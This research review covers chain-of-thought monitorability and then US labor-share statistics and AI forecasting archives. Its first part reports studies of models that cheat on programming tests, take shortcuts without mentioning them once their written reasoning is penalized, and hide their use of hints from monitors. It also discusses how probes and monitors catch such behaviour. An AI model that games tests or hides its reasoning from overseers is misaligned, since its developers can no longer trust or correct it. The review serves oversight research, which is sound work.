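Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once with a hint in which a user suggested the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer only when the hint was present. A monitor then had to detect this reliance from the second run alone. The original models used hints too unevenly for a fair comparison, so the researchers first trained them to use hints more.

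The most consistent monitor was a probe that read the model's internal activity while it produced the answer. It worked well with both written and latent reasoning, which suggests that evidence of the hint's influence remains inside the model in both cases. On grade-school mathematics, monitors that read the written steps could do as well as the probe, because an answer copied from a hint often didn't follow from the steps. Latent reasoning left no written steps to read. A monitor trained on text recovered from the hidden steps did as well as the probe on mathematics, but not on common-sense questions.

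The difference between tasks makes sense given how much the written steps helped on each. On mathematics, before the extra training, the model that wrote out its steps got 61.9% of answers right, compared with 25.5% for the one that answered immediately. On common-sense questions it did worse, at 62.9% compared with 68.3%. If a model can reach an answer without its written reasoning, that reasoning may reveal little about how it got there.

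The findings are less reassuring for outsiders, because only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. A customer or independent evaluator who sees only text would therefore lose more from latent reasoning than the developer would. A one-billion-parameter model that researchers trained to follow hints is also very different from Astra.

For looped models the evidence is mixed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, changed the number of loops in two Ouro models while leaving everything else the same. They gave the model a hint or an extra condition and measured how often a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had used it. Their score allows for the fact that some answers would have been right anyway. If P₁ and P₀ are the success rates with and without the hint, then at least

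R = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ P₁

of the hinted successes must be due to the hint. The score is the share of hinted successes that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 100%. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, so R is 0.5. If the monitor flags 30% of the successes, the score is 60%.

In some tests, Wang and colleagues told the model not to mention the hint. In these tests, doubling the loops made the smaller Ouro model noticeably harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks.

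| Task | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning did not fully explain these drops. On the other five tasks, the scores from the chain of thought were fairly stable. The logic result comes from at most 50 questions. Eight loops is also twice Ouro's default, so a model built for eight might behave differently.

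Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. This comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Together, the two results suggest that adding loops to a model can hide some of its reasoning, but that the effect is too small or too dependent on the task to make looped models less monitorable as a group.

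Tools for analyzing internal activity also seem to work reasonably well when the architecture changes. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that carry information forward in a compressed state instead of looking back at every earlier token. The tools included one for reading predictions from intermediate layers and one for steering a model by changing its activity, and most of them worked. Ferreira and colleagues' probes are further evidence that such tools can work on newer designs. But both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and finding one known signal is much easier than explaining everything a model does.

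### Larger models and written steps

Even in an ordinary transformer, a chain of thought can be an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when nine open models had settled on an answer, and compared that with when the answer appeared in the text. The two times matched on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model kept writing what looked like deliberation after its internal answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of these steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged.

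Agreement depended more on the task than on the model. Llama 3.1 8B had 91% agreement on logic problems and 28% on planning problems. The measure is indirect, because the logit lens can miss internal activity that doesn't resemble an answer. Still, the results suggest that monitors already lacked a full account with older designs.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found that larger models depended more on their written steps than smaller ones did, on a task that requires step-by-step work. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the arrangement after each one. Xin changed one of the written arrangements to a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model had relied on the text.

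Across 25 open-weight models, larger models relied more on their written steps. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters followed the altered step 16–18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 97–100% of the time. Small models often lose track of the boxes, so they can't follow an altered step reliably. But reliance still increased with size among the capable models when Xin counted only the problems that models had tracked correctly before the change. With four or more swaps and no written steps, no capable model did better than chance.

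This is compatible with OpenAI's results, although the two seem to conflict. On problems with only two swaps, the share that the instruction-trained Qwen3 models could solve without writing anything rose from 9% for the smallest model to 58% for the largest. Larger models rely heavily on the text for problems they can't solve internally, but there are fewer such problems.

Astra may be able to solve much harder problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested both models on competition mathematics problems, measuring difficulty by how long the problems take people. Without written reasoning, Sol could solve 3.6-minute problems half the time, while Astra could do the same with 30.9-minute problems, which take people nearly nine times as long. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. If the increase is mostly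 real, many tasks that once required a model to write out its reasoning no longer do. The decline would be relative, because written reasoning would be needed for a smaller share of tasks but could stay as informative as ever on the hardest ones.

### Training that changes what models write

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that the weaker GPT-4o could catch OpenAI's o3-mini cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. The paper warned that penalizing a model for what it writes there might teach it to hide its cheating rather than stop.

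Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this that Google later found in its own training. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng quotes, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

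If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1), while the mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this compares only two small runs, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

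Training can also work in the other direction. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing chains of thought that carry information about what they go on to do. The method samples several chains for the same prompt and asks how much more likely an output is after its own chain than after a chain picked at random from the group. For an output o that follows chain z, with n chains in the group, the reward is

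log p(o | z) − log[(p(o | z₁) + … + p(o | zₙ)) ÷ n],

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are two chains, and a one-word output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47. If the output were equally likely after either chain, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would tell a monitor nothing about which output to expect.

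The method focuses on the least informative chains. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, because the model could otherwise earn the reward by developing a private code. No monitor is used in training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

Anwar and colleagues first tried this on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. Training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains of thought lowered its monitorability on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

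A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it. The training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer chains of thought alone raised the catch rate to only 3.9%. The monitor still missed almost two thirds of the cheating, but a developer who notices a loss of monitorability may be able to undo part of it without making the chains much longer.

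### What explains the drop in Astra

OpenAI doesn't blame Astra's architecture for making chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives three other reasons why OpenAI can't rely on this monitoring as much as before: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are becoming much smarter without written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a detailed critique of the system card, quotes Korbak attributing the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

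The system card makes a narrower claim, that OpenAI is "quite confident" architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. It doesn't say the same about the shorter chains of thought that account for most of the drop in monitorability. OpenAI also found that controllability rose along with what Astra can do without written reasoning. Looping gives a model more computation per word and could contribute to that ability, so greater intelligence and a new architecture are not entirely separate explanations.

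*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that greater ability alone can't explain Astra's time horizon without written reasoning. It estimates that Astra's general progress should have raised this horizon to 5–9 minutes, but the measured value was 30.9 minutes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimate is informal and the test problems may have leaked into the training data.

Its point about reinforcement learning is stronger. OpenAI's earlier research found that this kind of training reduces controllability, but Astra's controllability rose during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade the chain of thought directly, but indirect pressure remains possible. Supervising a model's messages, which Pachocki mentions, could create such pressure if habits the model learns in its messages carry over to its private reasoning.

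Experiments best support the explanation that direct pressure on written reasoning can make a model less monitorable, because Google had a comparison run. For Astra, the evidence points to a greater ability to reason without text, probably combined with some indirect effect of training. Size alone is a poor explanation, because Xin's larger models relied more on their written steps. Looping may have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. The cleanest test would be to train two models at close to Astra's scale that differ only in whether they loop, which would be very expensive.

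### Three predictions from 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., July 2025), by researchers at several AI companies and research groups, is the best-known warning about this kind of decline. It called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety and recommended more research on monitoring it. The threats it considered included training pressure and architectures that reason in latent form. It gave no date or amount, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It was right about the direction, at least for OpenAI's models, but Astra's chains became less informative mostly by getting shorter, and latent-reasoning architectures have so far had little demonstrated effect.

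*AI 2027* was more specific. In its scenario, a leading company's model starts to reason in "neuralese", a form of latent reasoning, in March 2027. Scoring this prediction requires deciding what counts as neuralese. If Astra's limited looping is enough, it happened about six months early. If the model has to carry its reasoning from step to step without text, as the scenario describes, Astra doesn't qualify and the prediction is still open. The public may also not know when it happens. It learned about Astra's looping from a news report, before OpenAI had disclosed any details.

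The third prediction is a target for progress in interpretability, the other way of understanding models. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Scoring the prediction would require a list of problems and a threshold for "reliably", and Amodei gave neither. "By 2027" could also mean either the beginning or the end of the year.

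As of December 2026 Anthropic had not reached the goal. That month Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Full explanations had proved hard to obtain. Work on methods that translate internal activity into ordinary text was going better, and some of Anthropic's working monitors already build on these methods, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

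The team's move away from complete explanations is weak evidence that models are becoming harder to understand, because the team never had a complete explanation and its partial tools are improving. The move may also have made Amodei's target easier to reach, since that target concerned detecting problems, which doesn't require a full account of how a model works.

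## Official statistics and expert surveys: the labor share of experts

Employees in the United States received 49.6% of the country's gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which may be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is weak evidence that AI is taking over expert work, because it covers all employees, not just experts, and most of the long decline came before ChatGPT. The share of expert tasks that people do and the share of AI research budgets that goes to staff rather than computing are more direct measures.

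### The national labor share

Gross domestic income is everything that people, companies and governments earn from production in a country. The national labor share is

employees' pay and benefits ÷ gross domestic income.

The 49.6% figure for workers' share of US income appears in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes it to the Commerce Department. The rest includes profits as well as taxes on production, depreciation of buildings and machines, and the earnings of self-employed people.

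A second official series measures compensation as a percentage of output in the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, households, nonprofits and general government. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Unlike the 49.6% figure, it includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labor.

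News reports often confuse the two series by describing the nonfarm business figure as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) both do this. Anyone who compared an earlier figure from one series with a later figure from the other would find a three-point fall that did not happen.

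Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the labor share in the nonfarm business sector fell from a high of 66.2% in late 1960 to mostly 54–57% since 2010. Crosby gives 63.9% for early 2000 and 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 52.8% for the second quarter in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

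A little algebra shows what moves the share. If w is hourly compensation, H is hours worked, p is the price of output and Y is the amount of output, the share is

wH ÷ pY = w ÷ (p × Y/H).

The labor share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than prices and output per hour combined. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 4.2% and output per hour rose 2.4%, so labor costs per unit of output rose 1.8%. Consumer prices rose about 3.5%. If the prices businesses charge rose as fast as consumer prices, the labor share would have fallen by about 0.9 percentage points.

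Reuters links the labor share's record low in the second quarter to a productivity boom in which output gains outpaced wages. Productivity can only partly explain the low, because its growth of 2.4% over a year is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Prices also affect the share. Labor's share fell even though workers' hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation.

### Why it is a poor guide to experts and to AI

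Experts could receive a growing share of national income while the labor share falls. Suppose experts get 15% of national income and other workers get 37%, for a labor share of 52%. If the experts' share rises to 17% and the other workers' share falls to 33%, the labor share drops to 50%.

The 49.6% figure also leaves out many experts' earnings. A partner in a law firm or a doctor who owns a practice usually receives a share of the profits, which doesn't count as employee compensation. Dividing employees' pay by the income of a single industry, such as legal services, would be a closer measure, but it would still include receptionists' pay along with lawyers' and leave out the partners' profits.

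The timing doesn't fit AI as the main cause, either. Roughly 80% of the decline in the nonfarm business share since early 2000 (8.9 of 11.2 points) had happened by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when the share was about 55%. AI could have contributed to the fall in 2026, but not necessarily by replacing workers. If chip makers earn large profits from data center construction, the labor share falls even if every worker keeps the same job and pay. Chips that wear out or become obsolete quickly also lower the 49.6% figure, because gross income includes the cost of replacing them.

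Studies of individual workers are more informative, but they conflict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a company had adopted AI. Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Together these studies make it plausible that AI has had some effect on beginners, but they give no reason to attribute the national decline to AI.

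### Tasks and research budgets

The task share is the fraction of the work in a field that people do. If task i would take a person wᵢ hours, and people do a fraction hᵢ of it, the task share is

(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ).

In programming, the share of tasks that people still do depends heavily on what counts as a task. AI wrote about 90% of pull requests at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but Claude Code users still made most of the planning decisions. Suppose writing code once took 40% of an engineer's time, and people now do a tenth of that work and 90% of everything else, including reviewing AI's work. People's share of tasks is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 58%.

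The weights have to come from a fixed starting date. If AI writes a million lines of code that nobody would have paid a person to write, the human share of all lines falls sharply, though people may be working as much as before. Disclosures of AI use in mathematics papers may not show how much of the work AI did, since an author who used it to check one step can make the same disclosure as one who used it to find the whole proof.

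Surveys of working hours cover more fields, but they measure how far AI has spread, not how much work it has taken over. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that people used generative AI in 1.3–5.4% of all US work hours in late 2024, though a person was still working during each of those hours.

For AI research, the corresponding measure of money is

staff pay ÷ (staff pay + computing costs).

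The labor share has probably fallen at the companies that train the largest models, even if their researchers are better paid. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, spending on those training runs would still grow about threefold or fourfold a year, and payrolls would have to grow as fast to keep the labor share from falling.

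That argument implies that the staff share will fall, but not by how much, and it could be wrong. Competition for a few well-known researchers can raise pay very quickly, especially when companies pay in stock that is rising in price. Accounting also affects the share, since a company that rents computing power records the whole cost at once, while one that buys chips spreads the cost over several years. A falling staff share does not show that researchers matter less, because each researcher may become more valuable with more computing power to direct.

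### What economists and other forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked five groups to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours to complete on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The fifth group was 401 members of the public.

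The expert sample is small and selective. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this can't correct for other differences, such as a stronger interest in AI among people willing to spend a day on the subject.

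Respondents gave one forecast for the world as they expected it and others for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

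In the best-known result, the median economist expected labor force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Labor force participation is the percentage of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, excluding soldiers on active duty and people in institutions such as prisons.

AI accounts for only part of that fall. In the slow scenario, where AI should displace few people, the median forecast for 2050 was 59.2%, a fall of 2.8 points that comes mostly from an aging population and other trends. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 points to AI. That is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure AI's effect alone.

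The median also doesn't show how much the economists disagreed. In their pooled probability distributions for the rapid scenario, about 14% of the probability lay below 45% participation in 2050. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median economist expected participation of 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050.

Labor force participation does not measure a labor share, because it includes unemployed people who are looking for work and would stay the same if everyone kept a job at half the pay. The survey question that came closest to covering experts was about business and analytical occupations, which made up 20.4% of the labor force in 2025. Economists expected this share to be 22% in 2050, or 20% in the rapid scenario. Superforecasters expected a much larger drop in that scenario, to 16%.

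Economists therefore expected this group to grow slightly as a share of the labor force, from 20.4% to 22%, while the labor force shrank from 62.6% to 58.3% of adults. The group's share of all adults would thus stay at about 12.8%. In the rapid scenario, it would fall to 11% of adults. However, the category is a set of industries, including finance, information and professional services. It includes a bank's cleaners but leaves out doctors and teachers, whom the survey counts under care and service work.

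The economists' forecasts for individual occupations show that they expected AI to have little influence on who loses work by 2030. Most predicted growth for health professionals and decline for clerks. But across all occupations, their predictions were not clearly related to an existing measure of how much of each job language models could speed up.

### How the labor-share forecasts are doing

Respondents also forecast the labor share of the nonfarm business sector, the series that stood at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026. The graph they saw showed it at 55.5% at the start of 2025. The table gives the median forecasts and groups people from AI companies with policy researchers as AI experts.

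| Group | Start of 2030 | Start of 2030, rapid scenario | Start of 2050 | Start of 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| AI experts | 54.0% | 50.0% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| Superforecasters | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| General public | 55.0% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 48.0% |

Every group predicted a decline, but by late 2026 the labor share was already below the lower quartile of each group's forecasts for 2030. This means that at least three quarters of the people in every group expected the share to be higher in 2030 than it was in late 2026. The median economist expected it to fall 1.2 points in five years, and it fell 2.8 points in less than two.

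It is too early to call this a failure, because the question concerns the start of 2030 and the share could recover by then. It has moved between about 54% and 57% for much of the period since 2010. Some of the gap may also come from revisions to the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its preliminary estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, and such revisions can change the labor share. If later data also lowered the figure for early 2025, the real fall was smaller than 2.8 points.

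Part of the fall had also happened before the survey closed. In the first quarter of 2026, when the last answers came in, the published share was 53.7%, already below all four medians. Respondents couldn't have known this figure, which came out in June. A person who repeated the 55.5% on the graph would so far have done worse than any of the groups.

The same economists have so far predicted growth more accurately. Their median forecast was that GDP would grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, and nonfarm business output grew by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is what one would expect if forecasters underestimate declines in particular. But the evidence is weak, because it compares a single falling series with a single rising one over a short period, and the four groups' errors aren't independent, since everyone saw the same graph.

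### The constant share and official projections

For much of the twentieth century, economists treated the labor share as roughly constant, and many standard models build this in. In the most common one, output is

Y = AKᵃL¹⁻ᵃ,

where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and a is a fixed number between zero and one. If employers pay each worker the value of the last worker's contribution, the wage is (1 − a)Y ÷ L. Total wages are then (1 − a)Y, so labor receives the fraction 1 − a. With a at 0.36, the labor share is 64%, however much capital companies install or technology improves.

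The assumption worked well for decades. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a speech by Barr of the Federal Reserve, who said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after World War II and began to fall in 2001. The range is approximate, since the series reached 66.2% in 1960. The assumption failed after 2001. A forecast for the third quarter of 2026 that repeated the early-2000 figure of 63.9% would have been 11.2 points too high.

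Predicting a rebound would not have been much better. In 2010 a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that the share would return to 60%, the bottom of its old range. The share was mostly between 54% and 57% afterward, so that forecast would usually have been three to six points too high. A forecast of no change from 2010 onward would have been closer.

Official projections also show little change in participation. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects participation to average 62.4% from 2025 to 2029 and 62.1% from 2046 to 2050. The median economist in the survey expected 58.3% in 2050. The actual rate fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62.0% in February 2026. The February rate is slightly below the office's average for 2025 to 2029, but one month can't test a five-year average. The most important disagreement, over the rate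 around 2050, won't be settled for more than 20 years.

The economists forecast a much larger decline in the labor share than the budget office did. AI is probably not the only reason, since even their forecast for slow AI progress was 59.2%. If the budget office turns out to be right, the economists will have predicted too large a decline, which is the opposite of the mistake discussed in this report.

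### Why the share might hold or recover

Automation lowers the labor share by moving tasks from people to machines, but it can raise the value of the tasks that remain. In the simplest model, the fraction of their money that buyers spend on each task never changes. If people do 60% of the tasks, weighted by spending, they receive 60% of the income, so the labor share falls exactly as fast as their share of tasks. The case for a stable labor share therefore depends on these fractions changing as tasks are automated.

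Suppose people buy 100 units of manufactured goods and 100 hours of personal care, at $1 each. Workers receive 40% of the spending on goods and 80% of the spending on care, for a total of $120 out of $200, or 60%. AI then makes goods cheaper and cuts workers' share of the spending on goods to 20%.

| What happens to goods | Total spending | Workers' income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200 | $120 | 60% |
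| Price halves, people buy the same amount | $150 | $90 | 60% |
| Price falls by three quarters, people buy the same amount | $125 | $85 | 68% |
| Price halves, people buy twice as much | $200 | $100 | 50% |

The Baumol effect is the shift of spending toward work that is hard to automate. In the example, whether the labor share falls depends on how much more of a product people buy when it becomes cheap. For many professional services, either outcome is possible. If legal drafting becomes cheap, clients might spend most of their legal budget on advocacy by human lawyers, or they might order many more AI-written contracts.

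The survey gives some support to the idea that work will shift toward care. Economists expected care and service occupations to grow from about 46% of the labor force in 2025 to 52.5% in 2050, and to 57% in the rapid scenario. Many respondents expected new kinds of jobs to offset losses in the long run. Others pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to affect productivity, though a slow spread of AI would only delay a decline.

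Other economists are less optimistic about labor, though they disagree widely about how powerful AI will be. Acemoglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but still considers a falling labor share the most plausible result. Korinek has modeled an economy in which AI can do almost all work. In that model, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

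The economists in the survey mostly agree with them about the direction. At most a quarter expected a labor share above 52.2% in 2050, and the median forecast was only 52.0% even assuming slow AI progress. They made those forecasts when the share seemed to be about 55%, so they were not forecasting whether it would recover from its present level. But few expected it to return to its earlier level.

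Experienced experts may still do well for some time. In the occupations where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found fewer young workers, wages rose, which would make sense if companies were keeping fewer, more experienced people. In that case, income would move from beginners to established experts, and the experts' total share could hold steady. This may not last, because companies that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced people.

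## Forecast archives: how often declines are asked about and predicted

Of 33 numeric questions from three sets of AI forecasts, ten ask only about a rise, one asks only about a fall, and 22 leave the direction open. This partly supports the claim that forecasters rarely ask about declines, but most of the imbalance comes from benchmark scores, which can do little except rise. Records from other fields suggest that forecasters make a more general error, often expecting steady trends, whether falling or rising, to level off sooner than they do.

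### Counting the questions

The oldest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the number of questions at 59. The organizers put it at 172 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, probably because many questions had several dates.

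The other two sets are the 2025–26 survey in which economists and AI experts forecast the labor share and AI Digest's 2025 survey of 421 people.

A question counts as asking about a rise if its wording mentions only an increase or if it asks for a record high, such as the best score so far. It counts as asking about a fall if it mentions only a decrease or asks for a record low. Anything else counts as "either". Forecasts of one quantity for several dates count once. Yes-or-no questions don't count, and neither do questions about when something will happen, such as the one on the first advanced AI system that Hadshar (2023) discusses in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

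| Question set | Rise | Fall | Either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Survey of economists and AI experts, 2025–26 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | 1 | 22 | 33 |

The XPT row covers only the numeric AI questions that the organizers' public analyses describe, so the full list could have different proportions.

The one question about a fall asked for the lowest price of a gigaFLOPS, or a billion calculations per second, on a widely used processor. The next question in the tournament asked how much more efficient it would become to train a model to classify images. To compare both with an earlier model of AI progress, Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, converted the price into calculations per dollar and the efficiency gain into a halving time for the computing power needed.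 The table would show no falls if the first question were measured in calculations per dollar, and two if it were instead left as a price and the second were measured as a halving time.

If question writers were equally likely to choose rises and falls, 11 questions with a direction would include at most one fall only 0.6% of the time (12 ÷ 2,048). But eight of the ten rises are benchmark scores, which are hardly independent choices. If the benchmarks in each set count as one question, four rises and one fall remain, and a result with so few falls would occur 19% of the time. There is also no reason to expect equal numbers of rises and falls, since nobody knows what share of the AI quantities worth forecasting are falling.

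The economists worded their questions about labor force participation and the labor share neutrally, which left room for forecasts of decline. They also asked people to rank occupations by employment growth, and explained the task with one example of a 20% loss and one of a 20% gain.

The subjects of the 33 questions are better evidence of neglect than their wording. None of them concerns the open-weight lag, the supply of training text, people's capacity to check AI's work, or monitorability. Only the expert labor share has closely related questions on the list. The closest item to oversight, a yes-or-no question in the survey of economists, concerns how much oversight AI needs rather than how much people can provide. It is about whether a panel would agree in 2030 that AI systems "require minimal oversight for most tasks".

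Forecasters can be scored only on questions they were asked. The AI Digest survey measured how well 421 people predicted rising test scores, but it didn't ask about declines, so it doesn't show how well they would predict them.

### How questions get chosen

Question writers prefer quantities that somebody already measures. Five of the seven numeric questions in the AI Digest survey were about benchmarks. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks that current models mostly fail, because a test that models already pass can't show progress. A list of questions about benchmarks will therefore tend to cover rises more than declines, even if the question writers have no preference.

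Other quantities are harder to measure. No official source reports how much US electricity goes to AI, so the organizers of the economists' survey estimated the 2024 share themselves, at 1.0%. If no credible report exists when the forecasts come due, they plan to settle the answer with the help of at least three experts. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of good data also partly explains why people in the AI Digest survey predicted real-world effects less well than benchmark scores.

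Some quantities are too new to appear on older lists. OpenAI published its monitorability tests in 2025, so the XPT's organizers could hardly have asked about them in 2022. Older lists also miss some rising quantities. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, the abilities people were discussing most nine years later.

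The interests of organizers and sponsors also affect which questions are asked. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research, and about half of the survey's questions concern benchmarks related to such research. The Forecasting Research Institute built one round of its expert panel around the same mechanism, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion as topics for the next AI Digest survey, and says the organizers focused on the developments they considered most important to track.

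People who expect explosive progress naturally ask about things that could grow very fast. That can't fully explain why they rarely ask about declines, because many of them also worry about losing oversight of AI. They have published warnings about this loss but have rarely turned them into numeric questions.

One reason may be that such questions are hard to resolve. *Long list of AI questions*, which was recommended to the funder Open Philanthropy, separates questions suitable for a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort. It describes the boundary as fairly arbitrary, since some platforms require much more precise wording than others. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that tournaments suit extreme risks poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard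 to find.

As a partial remedy, Sempere describes asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. Oversight capacity seems well suited to this, because no single number measures reviewers' time, coverage and skill. However, asking more questions costs more, and forecasters may find a set of near-identical questions dull.

Even a clear question can become impossible to score. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, which left the organizers with no rating to check. A question about monitorability would carry the same risk, because it would depend on companies continuing to publish comparable tests.

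### Falling quantities in the 2022 tournament

The outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions are now known, enough for a small test of whether the same forecasters did worse on falling quantities than on rising ones.

| | AI | Climate technology |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to rise | Test scores and spending on training: expected too little change | Carbon dioxide captured from the air: expected too much |
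| Expected to fall | Price of computing: expected too little change | Price of hydrogen made with renewable power: expected too much |

The price of computing is the clearest missed decline. By 2023, estimates of calculations per dollar already exceeded the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 and fell outside the 90% interval around it. Hadshar reports that some participants used outdated figures and so predicted a future lowest price above the one already available, although a record low cannot rise.

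Forecasters made the opposite mistake with hydrogen. Superforecasters expected a price of $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

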